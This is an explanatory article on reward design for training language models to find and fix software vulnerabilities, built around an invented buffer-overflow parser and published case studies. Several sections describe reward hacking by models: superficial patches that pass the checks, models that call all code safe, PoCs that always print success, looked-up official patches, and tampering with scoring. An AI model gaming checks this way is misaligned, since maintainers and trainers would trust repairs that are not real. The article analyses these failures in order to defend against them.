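# Reward design for AI systems that find and fix security vulnerabilities

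## How an AI system is trained to repair vulnerable code

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program break a security rule, for example by reading memory it should not. Developers remove vulnerabilities by writing patches, which are changes to the program's code. Language models can also write patches, and reinforcement learning is one way to make them better at it. The model attempts tasks many times, an automatic procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely.

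The reward has to come from something a computer can check. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is secure, so designers use narrower signals, namely that the known attack no longer works or that the program's own tests still pass. A patch can satisfy both signals and still leave the program open to a slightly different attack, or remove behaviour that legitimate users rely on. Reward design here means choosing and combining signals so that such patches receive as little reward as possible.

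Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that software security is now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities, whereas it was previously limited by finding them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of the affected projects had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about one in eight of those reported. Patches lag behind reports, so part of that gap should close with time. The figures are Anthropic's own, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to an earlier set because the company had not released the details behind it.

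Maintainers describe the same pressure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, says it receives up to 70 security reports and enquiries a month, compared with about nine in 2025. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities, but engineers had to read and answer all of them. Automatic repair would relieve maintainers only if they could trust the patches.

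### A parser with one flaw

Take an invented program that receives messages over a network. Each message states its own length, n, and the program copies that many bytes into a buffer with room for 64:

```c
void copy_body(char body[64], const char *src, size_t n) {
    memcpy(body, src, n);   /* nothing compares n with 64 */
}
```

Two parts of the parser call this routine, a text path for readable messages and a binary path for compact ones. Both pass it the length stated by the sender, so an attacker can choose n. A message with n = 40 fits in the buffer, but with n = 200 the routine writes 136 bytes past the end, overwriting whatever the program stores next to it in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program. Flaws this simple occur in real software. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-40528, in which the OpenSC smart-card software copied data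 into a 32-byte buffer without checking its length.

A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or script that triggers a vulnerability. The known PoC for the parser sends n = 200 through the text path. Someone may have written it after reading the code or found it by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on a repair system that works from exploits, points out that a PoC demonstrates only one failing execution and doesn't cover similar payloads, encodings or entry points. The parser's PoC doesn't exercise the binary path, which reaches the same faulty routine.

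An overflow may not crash the program, because the program may never use the overwritten bytes again. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that reports illegal memory access as it happens. *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*, by Team Atlanta, a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reproduces a report from AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer. The report gives the type of error (a stack buffer overflow), the size of the illegal write (one byte) and the chain of function calls that led there, with file names and line numbers. For the parser, such a report would point to `copy_body`, called from the text path. This is the crash site, where the failure appears. The root cause is the missing comparison between n and 64. Here it is in the same function, but in other programs it may be far from the crash site.

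The PoC and the sanitizer cover only the attack. A functional test suite checks the program's intended behaviour by running it on benign inputs, which are legitimate inputs that do not trigger the vulnerability, and comparing the results with the expected ones. The parser's suite might contain a 10-byte text message, a 40-byte binary message and possibly a message of exactly 64 bytes. Only the functional tests would expose a patch that defeats the PoC by making the parser reject every message. Passing all these checks still does not prove that a patch is a real fix, which must remove the vulnerability for every triggering input and keep the intended behaviour.

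### One training episode

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns CVE entries into training tasks. Each task includes a written instruction phrased like a user's complaint, a recipe for building the environment, a reference patch, a functional test and a vulnerability test. The system accepts a task only if the vulnerability test fails and the functional test passes on the unpatched program, and both tests pass once the reference patch is applied.

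The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison of two builds. Normal inputs must work on both, and the triggering inputs must set off the target vulnerability on the vulnerable build but not on the other. The comparison guards against treating the absence of a crash as proof of a repair, since a program also does not overflow if it failed to build or never received the input.

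The episode begins when the model receives the repository and the report. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical setup for ordinary bug fixing, in which a model with 14 billion parameters works inside an isolated Docker container with no network connection. It runs shell commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits its change. To fix the parser, a model might run the PoC, read the sanitizer's report, open the file named there, add a check on n and submit.

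Next the training system builds the edited program, and many attempts fail at this step. Team Atlanta ran a patching tool 20 times on a flaw in the Nginx web server, and 5 of the patches compiled. When the prompt also contained two type definitions from elsewhere in the code, 18 of 20 compiled.

If the build succeeds, the PoC is run against the patched program, followed by the functional tests. The verifier is the automatic procedure that turns a model's output into a reward. In its simplest form, it gives 1 when everything passes and 0 otherwise, as in *What Broke & Why*, which used each repository's test suite. The verifier also needs protection from the model. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes separate permissions for the model's workspace, the running target and the private scoring, to limit rewards that come from altering the target, reading the answers or interfering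 with the score.

Last comes the update. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of independent attempts at the same task. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i and receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation over the group. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), which applies GRPO to detecting vulnerabilities, describes the group as its own baseline, because an attempt counts as good or bad only relative to the model's other attempts at that task. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those from attempts with a negative advantage.

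Suppose a group has 12 attempts, the size that Team Atlanta used, and 3 of them earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.3, so a success affects the update more when successes are rare. If all 12 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

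The patch affects this formula only through r_i. If the verifier runs only the known PoC and a few ordinary messages, an attempt that checks n in the text path alone gets the same advantage as one that repairs the shared routine. Training also reinforces a rare accepted error, an output that the verifier rewards although it fails the intended task, as strongly as a rare real fix.

Team Atlanta observed the effects of this arithmetic in a real training run. On some projects the reward stayed at zero for long stretches, and on many vulnerabilities single attempts earned the full reward well before the average began to climb. The run was small, with seven vulnerabilities. The model being trained had about 3 billion parameters and only chose which code to retrieve, while a larger model, GPT-4.1, wrote the patches in the evaluation. Three successive checkpoints led to sound patches for 9, 11 and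 10 of 18 vulnerabilities, differences too small to show steady improvement. The run is much stronger evidence of how such a training loop behaves than of how well a model can learn to write security patches.

Many systems are trained without running the program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that work on vulnerabilities often lacks reliable checks that a computer can execute. Several of those systems are instead rewarded for producing patches that resemble a reference patch.

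### Reward, score and gate

The results of the same PoC and test suite can serve as a training reward, a benchmark score or a merge gate. A training reward is used to update the model, while a benchmark score measures a finished model on a fixed set of tasks without changing it. A merge gate helps decide whether a patch enters a real program. Luo and colleagues use a single task format for a benchmark of 190 tasks and for more than 1,000 training environments. They trained by imitation, fine-tuning a model on recorded attempts without a reward, and the model's benchmark score rose from 5.3% to 35.8%.

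A merge gate judges few patches, so people can review them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) treats generated patches only as candidates. In its tests on six recent vulnerabilities, 26.0% of 6,080 patches removed the flaw without a security regression or a material change in the program's behaviour. The article also relays Anthropic's advice to verify patches by running them and to keep domain experts as the final reviewers. If a bad patch is accepted at this stage, the maintainers ship a vulnerable program that they believe they have repaired.

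No expert can read every attempt in a training run, so the reward has to come from an automated check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a Xiaomi model that trained on reproducing known vulnerabilities, requires this check to be accurate, deterministic and cheap to run. It rules out a language model as judge because such a judge gave different verdicts on the same PoC from one run to the next.

Most measurements of bad patches come from benchmarks and similar studies of finished models, and only some of their findings apply to training. The results for individual patches do apply. A superficial fix stops the observed attack but leaves the vulnerability exploitable or breaks intended behaviour. If such a fix passes a PoC and a test suite in a benchmark, it will also receive full reward in training that uses the same two checks. Benchmark studies are therefore a good source of examples of fixes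 that a reward will wrongly accept.

A benchmark's rate of such errors does not carry over to training. Suppose 20 of every 100 accepted patches in a benchmark are superficial. That share depends on the patches the tested model happened to write, and the model had probably never trained against those particular checks. Training first raises the probability of whichever kind of accepted patch the model reaches more easily, so the share may fall if real fixes come easily and rise if shortcuts do. At best, the 20% describes the start of a training run. It may not even be comparable with other results reported under the same benchmark name. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 66 repair systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and warn that one name can cover different task variants, numbers of allowed attempts and strengths of check.

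A model also has far more chances to stumble on a shortcut in training than in a benchmark, which usually allows a handful of tries. Team Atlanta trained its model on one vulnerability until success levelled off, then moved to the next. Mistakes are also harder to undo in training. 1Password excluded 400 of its 6,480 runs because the model appeared to have looked up the official patch. An evaluator can discard such runs afterwards, but in training the reward has already changed the model unless somebody catches the run before the update.

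Tests can also reject correct repairs, and this error too has a different effect in training than in a benchmark. Luo and colleagues found that when several valid repairs exist, a test may check for the behaviour of one and reject the others. A benchmark then slightly understates the model's ability. In training, if other attempts in the group succeed, the rejected repair gets a negative advantage and the model becomes less likely to write it again.

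## What counts as finding a vulnerability

The repair episode above began with an already confirmed vulnerability. A system that searches for vulnerabilities may report one that does not exist, so its reward needs a definition of a real finding. A real finding identifies a specific flaw that an attacker can reach and that has an observable security effect. The parser's missing length check qualifies because the sender chooses n and the sanitizer detects the overflow.

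Several weaker results can be mistaken for a finding, including alerts from static analysis tools. These tools examine code without running it, often by tracing paths from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, an operation that such data could make dangerous. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *PoC-Gym* that the tools over-approximate what a program can do. One path shown in the paper, for a database flaw in the JeecgBoot platform, ends at a line that only writes a message to a log. Someone still has to check whether an alert like this points to a real vulnerability.

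A model can also guess the type of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws into numbered classes, and "buffer overflow" is a good guess for almost any older parser written in C, even if the model never noticed the missing bounds check. Finally, a crash shows that the program has a bug, but it may not be the bug the model reported.

### Matching a label

The reward that is easiest to compute compares the model's answer with a label in a dataset. *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) took its GRPO rewards from the annotations in the BigVul, DiverseVul and CleanVul datasets. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning changes the form of the labelling problem but does not remove it. Errors in the labels become errors in the reward, and *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) rates the labels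 in BigVul and DiverseVul as inaccurate.

Li and colleagues also tested rewards based on the labels a model assigns to code. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on C and C++ functions, pairing each vulnerable function with its patched version. Training with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe" and −1 otherwise left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. Another reward required the right CWE class, or its direct parent or child, for vulnerable code. With this reward, the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Half of the functions were patched, so "safe" was correct half the time without any analysis, whereas a "vulnerable" verdict also needed the right class.

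In *Graph Is the Verifier*, a model trained with a verdict-only reward called both versions of a function vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under a fuller reward. The security company depthfirst describes a similar pattern in *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*. Its detector reported more vulnerabilities per task as training continued, and the company warns that rewarding mainly the share of real flaws found leads to more false alarms.

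Even a correct label may rest on wrong reasoning. Li and colleagues examined 400 answers the model gave before they trained it. In 138 of them the model correctly called the code vulnerable, but only 16 of those named a matching vulnerability class, and 9 of the 16 gave a root cause unrelated to the real one. Some answers that named the wrong class still described the right cause. The paper's percentages imply that only about 15 of the 138 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, but a reward based on the verdict alone would have gone to all 138.

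A reward can require the model to locate the vulnerability. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained small models at Cisco to search a repository, given only a description of a weakness class, and submit the vulnerable files. The reward measures how well the submitted files match the known vulnerable ones, with further terms for exploring the code and using the tools properly. On 500 tasks, their 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.223, compared with 0.229 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. F1 combines the share of submitted files that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable files that were submitted. A model that picks the right file for the wrong reason still gets full credit. Every task contained a vulnerability, so the scores do not show how often the models would flag code that has none. The benchmark includes patched repositories to measure this,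 but the reported experiments did not use them.

### Judging the explanation

To reward the reasoning itself, Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether an answer's root cause agreed with the CVE description and the official patch. In a more detailed version, a language model first writes a specification for each example, and the judge scores the answer against it:

R = 0.4 r_type + 0.2 r_location + 0.4 r_reasoning

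The type score is 1 or −1, while the other two can be 0, 0.5 or 1. *VULPO* (2025) had already used a reward with several dimensions for this task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, both judged rewards made training more stable than label matching, and the specifications improved it further but required more resources. The formula still rewards guessing. An answer that gets only the type right receives 0.4, which gives it a positive advantage in any group where the other attempts all name the wrong type.

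The choice of judge also matters. On 400 answers that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4.1 mini accepted 59 wrong ones, mostly because they gave the right vulnerability type or one close to it, while GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake. A weak judge therefore has much the same problem as label matching. The trained model might also have learned to write answers that its particular judge would accept, so the researchers scored it again with a different judge. The share of pairs it got right went from 21.1% to 20.9%, which is fairly good evidence against overfitting to one judge, although two language models could make the same mistakes.

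*Graph Is the Verifier* avoids a judge by checking the evidence against a code property graph, a map of the program's statements and of how data and control pass between them. Each point in the graph has a fixed number, and the model must cite the numbers that support its verdict:

R = 0.6 R_verdict + 0.2 R_evidence + 0.2 R_class

The evidence term is the F1 overlap between the model's citations and a reference set, so citing large amounts of code does not help. Adding this term raised the share of pairs that the model classified correctly from 28.9% to 37.8%. The comparison is exact, but the reference citations come from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's investigations entered the training data only if the verdict was right and the cited points were close to the function in question. The term therefore measures how closely the model's citations match Claude's, and a sound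 analysis that relies on other lines loses credit.

### Running the input

A PoC allows a more direct check, because the verifier can run it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the official patch. Its PoC succeeds if the sanitizer reports a crash on the unpatched program and none on the patched one.

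The second condition excludes many irrelevant crashes. During the evaluation, 759 PoCs also crashed the patched program, and most of them triggered a different flaw. A reward for any crash would have counted all 759 as reproductions of the target vulnerability. Manual analysis traced some of them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, so an input that fails a reproduction task can still be a real finding.

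The comparison can reject a valid PoC if the official patch is incomplete. Suppose the parser's patch checked n only in the text path. A PoC that sends n = 200 through the binary path would demonstrate the missing check, but it would crash both builds and receive no reward. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches in their benchmark and replaced those builds with fully repaired ones. Agents happened to expose these cases, so others may remain.

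*MiMo-V2.6* rejects the comparison partly for this reason and partly because unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict. Xiaomi's rule needs only the vulnerable build and the sanitizer report for the known flaw. It accepts a PoC if the new crash has the same error type as that report and the same topmost project-level stack frame, where frames are the function calls the report lists. In the parser, the top frame may be `memcpy`, which belongs to the C library, so the rule uses `copy_body`, the first frame from the project itself.

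Matching both the error type and the function matters because large C and C++ programs can have dozens of reachable crash paths. The task description comes from the same sanitizer report, so the prompt already contains both attributes that the verifier will check. Xiaomi contrasts this with CyberGym's descriptions, which it says are often too broad or wrong. A language model wrote those descriptions from developers' notes, though Wang and colleagues filtered out uninformative ones. The filter had 96% precision in a manual check of 300 examples.

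### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose `copy_body` also wrote a marker into the buffer at a position stated in the message, without checking that position. A short message could then overflow the buffer in the right function through a different flaw. Xiaomi's task names a function and an error type, so its rule would presumably accept this input as a reproduction of the length flaw. CyberGym's comparison would reject it, because a patch that only checks n leaves the marker flaw in place. With the incomplete patch described earlier, Xiaomi's rule gives the correct result and the comparison does not. A designer who has the resources to run both checks could set aside the inputs on which they disagree.

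Open-ended search has no target to match, so the verifier must decide when two crashes are one finding. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) counts distinct combinations of sanitizer, crash type and top three stack frames, excluding library functions. This method counts the parser's single missing check as two findings, because the text and binary paths call `copy_body` from different places. Crash counts can be well above the number of real flaws. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 search freely, it triggered 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities.

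Logic and access-control flaws may never cause a crash. If a program doesn't check permissions and shows one user another user's messages, every memory access is legal and the sanitizer reports nothing. CyberGym and Xiaomi's reward both depend on sanitizers, so neither can credit such a finding. The verifier must check for a different observable effect, such as a test account receiving a record it had no right to read.

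Results with such checks have not been encouraging so far. Gezgin and colleagues had language models write PoCs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, most of which don't cause a telltale crash. Each PoC had to test for a stated effect, such as the existence of a certain file, and print a success marker. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the run-time checks, but only 65 of those executed the known vulnerable code. Some of the failures printed the marker regardless of the outcome. Others attacked their own imitation of the flawed code, or created the expected file through ordinary, permitted use of the program.

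In one setting, the verifier also required the PoC to reach a suspected sink. With this requirement, 43 of 64 accepted PoCs reached the real vulnerable code, compared with 22 of 52 without it. The prompts also differed, so the requirement may not explain the whole gain. Reaching the code doesn't show that a PoC triggers the flaw, since a harmless 40-byte message also reaches `copy_body`. Checking for the forbidden effect itself would be safer than relying on a marker printed by the PoC.

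A flaw may also sit in code that no attacker can reach. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* inserted unreachable operations that look dangerous into real programs. A model could earn a reward based on reading the code by reporting one of these, but not a reward that requires a crash. Maintainers may still want to remove such a flaw, because a later change could expose it, but it is not yet a real finding. However, failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that nobody can. Even a reproducible crash can mislead if it occurs in a fuzzing harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, because the harness may call a function in a way that the real program never does.

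### Symptom and cause

If the reward depends on where the program crashes, the model can earn it by causing a crash in the right place, whether or not it can identify the missing check. This could train the model to focus on the symptom rather than the cause, although that is an inference from how the reward works, not an experimental result.

A model usually has to understand part of a vulnerability's cause to produce the crash at all. In CVE-2022-21723, an example from *Graph Is the Verifier*, the function that reads past the end of a buffer looks harmless by itself. The calling code moves the read position too far while parsing a malformed message, so a model has to study the caller before it can build a working input. It still doesn't have to work out which check would stop every such input, and a repair depends on that. An experiment could settle whether judging the root cause as well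 leads to better patches, by training one model on crash matching and another on crash matching plus a judged root cause, then comparing their patches.

### Fixes for flaws that were never there

A false finding also makes the reward for any later fix unreliable. Suppose a model reports the parser's flaw with a PoC that sends n = 40. That message is harmless both before and after the patch. A verifier that only checks the patched program would record the attack as blocked, so even an empty patch would pass. If one system earns reward for both finding and fixing, it can easily earn reward by reporting harmless inputs as attacks.

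A PoC that always prints success has the opposite effect, because no change to the project can stop it and even a perfect repair fails. In both cases every patch gets the same result from the PoC, so the PoC adds nothing to the differences between attempts that GRPO learns from. Any remaining differences come from the functional tests, so the model is trained to pass ordinary tests rather than to repair vulnerabilities.

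When Luo and colleagues build their tasks, they require the PoC to work on the unpatched program. This check rules out the message with n = 40 but not the PoC that always prints success. For known vulnerabilities, the verifier can also check whether execution reached the faulty code, as Gezgin and colleagues did with locations from the official patches. A newly discovered flaw has no official patch, so the verifier has to rely on the observed security effect, and a person may still have to confirm the cause.

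## What makes a fix real

Confirming a finding shows that a vulnerability exists, but to reward a patch, a designer must also define what it means to remove it. The definition has two conditions. Let p be the original program, p′ the patched program, and V(p, x) the statement that running p on input x breaks the relevant security rule.

- Security: for every input x, if V(p, x) holds, then V(p′, x) does not.
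- Behaviour: for every legitimate input x, p′ does what the program's developers intend it to do with x.

The rule for the parser is that no message may cause a write outside the 64-byte buffer. The security condition covers every message with n above 64, through either path and with any content. The behaviour condition covers the messages of up to 64 bytes that the parser should still read correctly.

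*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of conditions for access control, the rules about which users may see or change which data. It assumes an intended policy that allows or denies each possible request. The code is vulnerable if it allows a request that the policy denies. A repair must deny every request that exploits the reported flaw and must not newly deny any legitimate request.

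A patch could satisfy both versions and still create a new vulnerability. Suppose the original parser discarded messages of an unknown type, and a patch rearranges the code so that these messages now overflow a buffer. Neither condition applies to them, because they never broke the rule before and they are not legitimate. The security condition should therefore also require that no input that was safe in the original program breaks the rule in the patched one.

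### Why tests can refute a fix but not establish it

One failing test shows that a fix is wrong, but no finite number of passing tests can show that it is correct, because the two conditions cover far more inputs than anyone can run. There are more than 10^154 possible 64-byte message bodies, and a real server's behaviour may also depend on the messages it received earlier. Somebody could also write a wrong patch that passes any given finite set of tests, for example by rejecting only exact copies of the known PoCs. Showing that a fix is correct requires an argument about the code that covers every input, which a formal proof can sometimes provide.

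Five possible changes to the parser show how little the usual checks reveal:

| Change to the parser | Security | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reject n > 64 in `copy_body` | Holds | Holds |
| Reject n > 64 in the text path only | Fails for n = 200 through the binary path | Holds |
| Reject only n = 200 | Fails for n = 201 | Holds |
| Enlarge the buffer to 256 bytes | Fails for n = 300 | Holds |
| Reject every message | Holds | Fails for any ordinary message |

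All five changes stop the known PoC, which sends n = 200 through the text path. Only the last would fail the functional tests. The first four are plausible patches, meaning they pass every available check, but only the first is a real fix.

Early research on program repair did not distinguish between passing tests and fixing the underlying fault. According to Liu, He and colleagues, GenProg, an early automatic repair system, counted a patch as a repair if the program then passed its whole test suite. Later researchers found that repair tools can fit their patches to the tests without fixing the fault.

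Better tests catch more bad patches, but not all of them. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) read generated patches that had passed even the tests the developers wrote for the official fix. Some patches deleted an assertion (a check that stops the program when something has gone wrong) or changed a variable just before the assertion so that it always held. Others allocated far more memory than the program needed, like the 256-byte buffer in the table.

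### The rule, the root cause and the crash

The definition depends on which rule V refers to. *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that vulnerability descriptions often mix: the root cause in the code, the security requirement that the code violates, and the consequence for the victim. For one flaw in eCryptfs, the Linux kernel's file-encryption layer, the root cause was that the code did not compare the length of a key signature with the size of its buffer. The violated requirement was that writes stay inside the buffer. The consequence was a system crash, or possibly an attacker gaining privileges.

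V should refer to the requirement. If it referred to the consequence, "the program crashes", a patch that let the parser keep running after an overflow would count as a fix. If it referred to the root cause, "`copy_body` does not compare n with 64", the definition would exclude other sound repairs, such as having both callers check n before calling the routine, or having the parser allocate a buffer of n bytes, within some sensible limit.

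The root cause still matters for judging a patch because it explains why a whole set of inputs breaks the rule. A reviewer who knows the parser lacks a length check can see that adding one in the shared routine covers both paths.

Mitigations and general hardening can be worthwhile, but they are not fixes. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit but leaves it in place. For example, compilers can put a marker value next to a buffer and stop the program if an overflow changes it. This may keep an attacker from taking control, but the program still writes outside the buffer, and the attacker can still shut the program down. General hardening makes code more robust without addressing the reported flaw. Liu, Huang and colleagues give the example of a message parser that copies too many bytes, and a patch that checks only whether the destination pointer is null. The check is harmless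 and might prevent some other failure, but the overflow remains exploitable.

A guard at the crash site is often superficial, because it deals with one place where the fault becomes visible. But it can be a real fix if every dangerous input must pass through it. Yu and colleagues describe a memory error in PHP that occurred because a function did not account for "virtual" class properties, which have no stored value. The developers made the function skip such properties. A repair tool instead checked that each memory access stayed within bounds. The researchers judged the tool's patch functionally correct, though harder to understand. The position of an edit is therefore useful evidence about a patch, but it cannot replace the two conditions.

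### mruby: a guard far from the fault

CVE-2022-1276 shows what happens when a guard does not cover the fault. It affected mruby, a compact implementation of Ruby. A compiler turns a Ruby script into bytecode, which a virtual machine runs. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them separately, but it packs 15 or more into an array.

Some assignments carry a keyword argument and the assigned value in addition to the ordinary positional arguments. With 13 positional arguments, the total is 15, so the compiler should pack them. It tested for the wrong number. In simplified form:

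```c
/* compiler, when a keyword argument is present */
if (n == 14) pack_into_array();        /* should be 13 */

/* virtual machine */
if (argc == 15) args = contents_of(argv[0]);
```

The virtual machine received 15 separate arguments, treated the first as an array holding all the others, and read memory outside any valid object. The sanitizer reported the failure in the virtual machine, but the root cause was in the compiler. The compiler had already finished, so its functions did not appear in the report's stack trace.

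*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' repair with one written by an AI agent. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent added a check in the virtual machine that the first argument was an array, which stopped the known PoC.

The agent's patch fails both conditions. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an illegal read. If the first argument is itself an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the complete argument list, and the program computes a wrong result without crashing. A sanitizer can't detect this second failure, just as it can't detect the access-control flaws discussed earlier.

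### PHP: an error instead of a list

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. In the flaw that Yu and colleagues examine, the function had to decide whether to treat its endpoints as characters or as numbers. It added the internal type codes of the two arguments and took a large enough sum to mean that both were strings. Some mixed pairs reached the same sum, and the function then read a number as if it were a string. The developers replaced the sum with a separate test of each argument:

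```c
/* before: choose the numeric branch if ... */
if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)

/* developers' fix */
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

The proof of concept, `range(9.9, '0')`, crashed PHP. A repair tool left the faulty condition unchanged and added checks just before the program read the strings, so that the function raised an error if either argument was not a string. This patch stopped the crash and passed PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests.

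However, `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call. PHP's documentation allows mixing numbers and numeric strings, and the correct result is a list of ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers added a test that checks for this list, and the tool's patch failed it by raising an error.

This case is why the behaviour condition refers to legitimate inputs rather than benign ones. The PHP call is not benign, because it triggers the vulnerability, but a user may reasonably write it. The parser should reject the 200-byte PoC message, but here the program should accept the PoC and return the right answer. A verifier that only checks for crashes cannot distinguish these cases.

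### plexus-utils: the right check with the wrong boundary

The plexus-utils library unpacks archives for Maven, a build tool for Java. An archive entry has a name, which the library used to work out where to write the file. An entry called `../escape.txt` could therefore place a file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the resulting path began with the path of the target folder. *P2Patch* traces what happened next. The two checks, shortened, were:

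```java
// 2016: accept if
filePath.startsWith(dirPath)

// 2025: accept if
canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    || canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)
```

The first check tests only whether the file's path begins with the same characters as the target folder's path. If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, an entry named `../target_EVIL/f` leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which passes the check, so the library writes the file into a neighbouring folder. The 2025 version converts both paths to a standard form and then requires a separator after the folder's name, so the neighbouring folder no longer matches.

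The 2016 patch was in the right place, and its developers understood the kind of attack. It blocked the reported entry and any longer chain of `../` that led to an unrelated folder. But the boundary of the check was wrong, and a test suite built from variations on the original attack could easily have missed the error. The gap remained for more than nine years and was eventually assigned its own identifier, CVE-2025-67030.

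A patch can therefore be incomplete in at least two ways. The plexus-utils check ran on every entry but accepted some dangerous values. A correct length check in only the parser's text path rejects every dangerous value there but leaves the binary path unprotected. Testing more variations of the payload would help expose the first error, while finding the second requires testing other entry points.

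### Removing the feature

Deleting the vulnerable code is the surest way to satisfy the security condition. If the parser no longer accepts binary messages, nobody can use them to attack it. Whether this is a real fix depends on whether the parser should still accept them. If clients rely on binary messages, the patch fails the behaviour condition, even if it passes a test suite that contains only text messages.

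Maintainers sometimes retire a risky feature. Their decision changes the intended behaviour, so a patch that removes the feature then satisfies both conditions. A model in training has no authority to make that decision, so a reward should treat the feature as behaviour to keep unless the task explicitly permits removal. Liu, He and colleagues observed an extreme form of the feature-removal shortcut in patches that blocked an attack by denying access to all users.

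A check in the source code may also be missing from the program that runs. Yu and colleagues describe a generated patch for LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, that was meant to detect when the sum of two signed integers exceeds the largest number their type can hold. The patch added the numbers, then checked whether the result was larger than the first. In C++ this kind of overflow is undefined behaviour, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and remove the check. The patch could then work in one build and fail in another, so p′ has to mean the compiled program, built with the same settings as the version its users will run.

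### Official fixes that fall short

The plexus-utils case shows that developers' own patches, a natural standard for judging generated ones, can also fail. In the broader access-control study, Liu, He and colleagues collected 46 vulnerabilities from six web applications and ran the official patches through the same tests as the generated ones. Five official patches failed at least one test, and a sixth left a related operation unprotected.

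Two of the failures occurred in OpenEMR, a medical records system. In CVE-2022-4505, a patient could open another patient's appointment by changing a number in the request. The official patch searched for the requested appointment in a list of the patient's own appointments. PHP's search function returns the position of the match, and the first position is 0, which PHP treats as false. The patch therefore locked patients out of the first appointment in their list. OpenEMR corrected the error nearly two years later.

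CVE-2023-2946 allowed reception staff to read and change prescriptions in OpenEMR. The official patch checked for a permission called "prescriptions", but the system's name for that permission was "rx". The check therefore rejected physicians too, and they couldn't write prescriptions until OpenEMR corrected the name about two months later. As far as the tests could show, the patch fixed the vulnerability, but it broke a function that physicians were entitled to use.

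The remaining failures were in Usememos, a note-taking application. Three of its official patches did not stop the attack in the study's PoC test, and one of those also failed the functional test. These cases are weaker evidence than those from OpenEMR because they depend on tests that the researchers wrote with the help of language models and checked by running them, whereas the OpenEMR developers' later corrections independently confirm the faults there. The sample is too small and too concentrated in a few projects to estimate how often official patches fail in general.

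The sixth patch concerned Apache InLong, a framework for moving data between systems. CVE-2023-31066 let users delete other people's data sources. The official patch added permission checks to the operations for deleting, stopping and restarting a source, but not to `forceDelete`, which removes all the sources in a given data stream. Many model-written patches protected `forceDelete` as well, although nobody had asked for it. The researchers confirmed that the official version could still be exploited through that operation, and the maintainers patched it in June 2026.

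*P2Patch* reports similar gaps over a longer period. It examines 23 gaps that official fixes left open in 19 projects. Developers later closed 14, after a median of just over two years, and 9 were still present in August 2026. Some of the 9 may not be exploitable in practice, because an attacker may have no way to reach the code. The 14 closed gaps are better evidence that official fixes can be incomplete.

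### Does a real fix have to match the developers' patch?

A patch might have to match the developers' patch to be correct, or a match might be enough to guarantee that it is correct.

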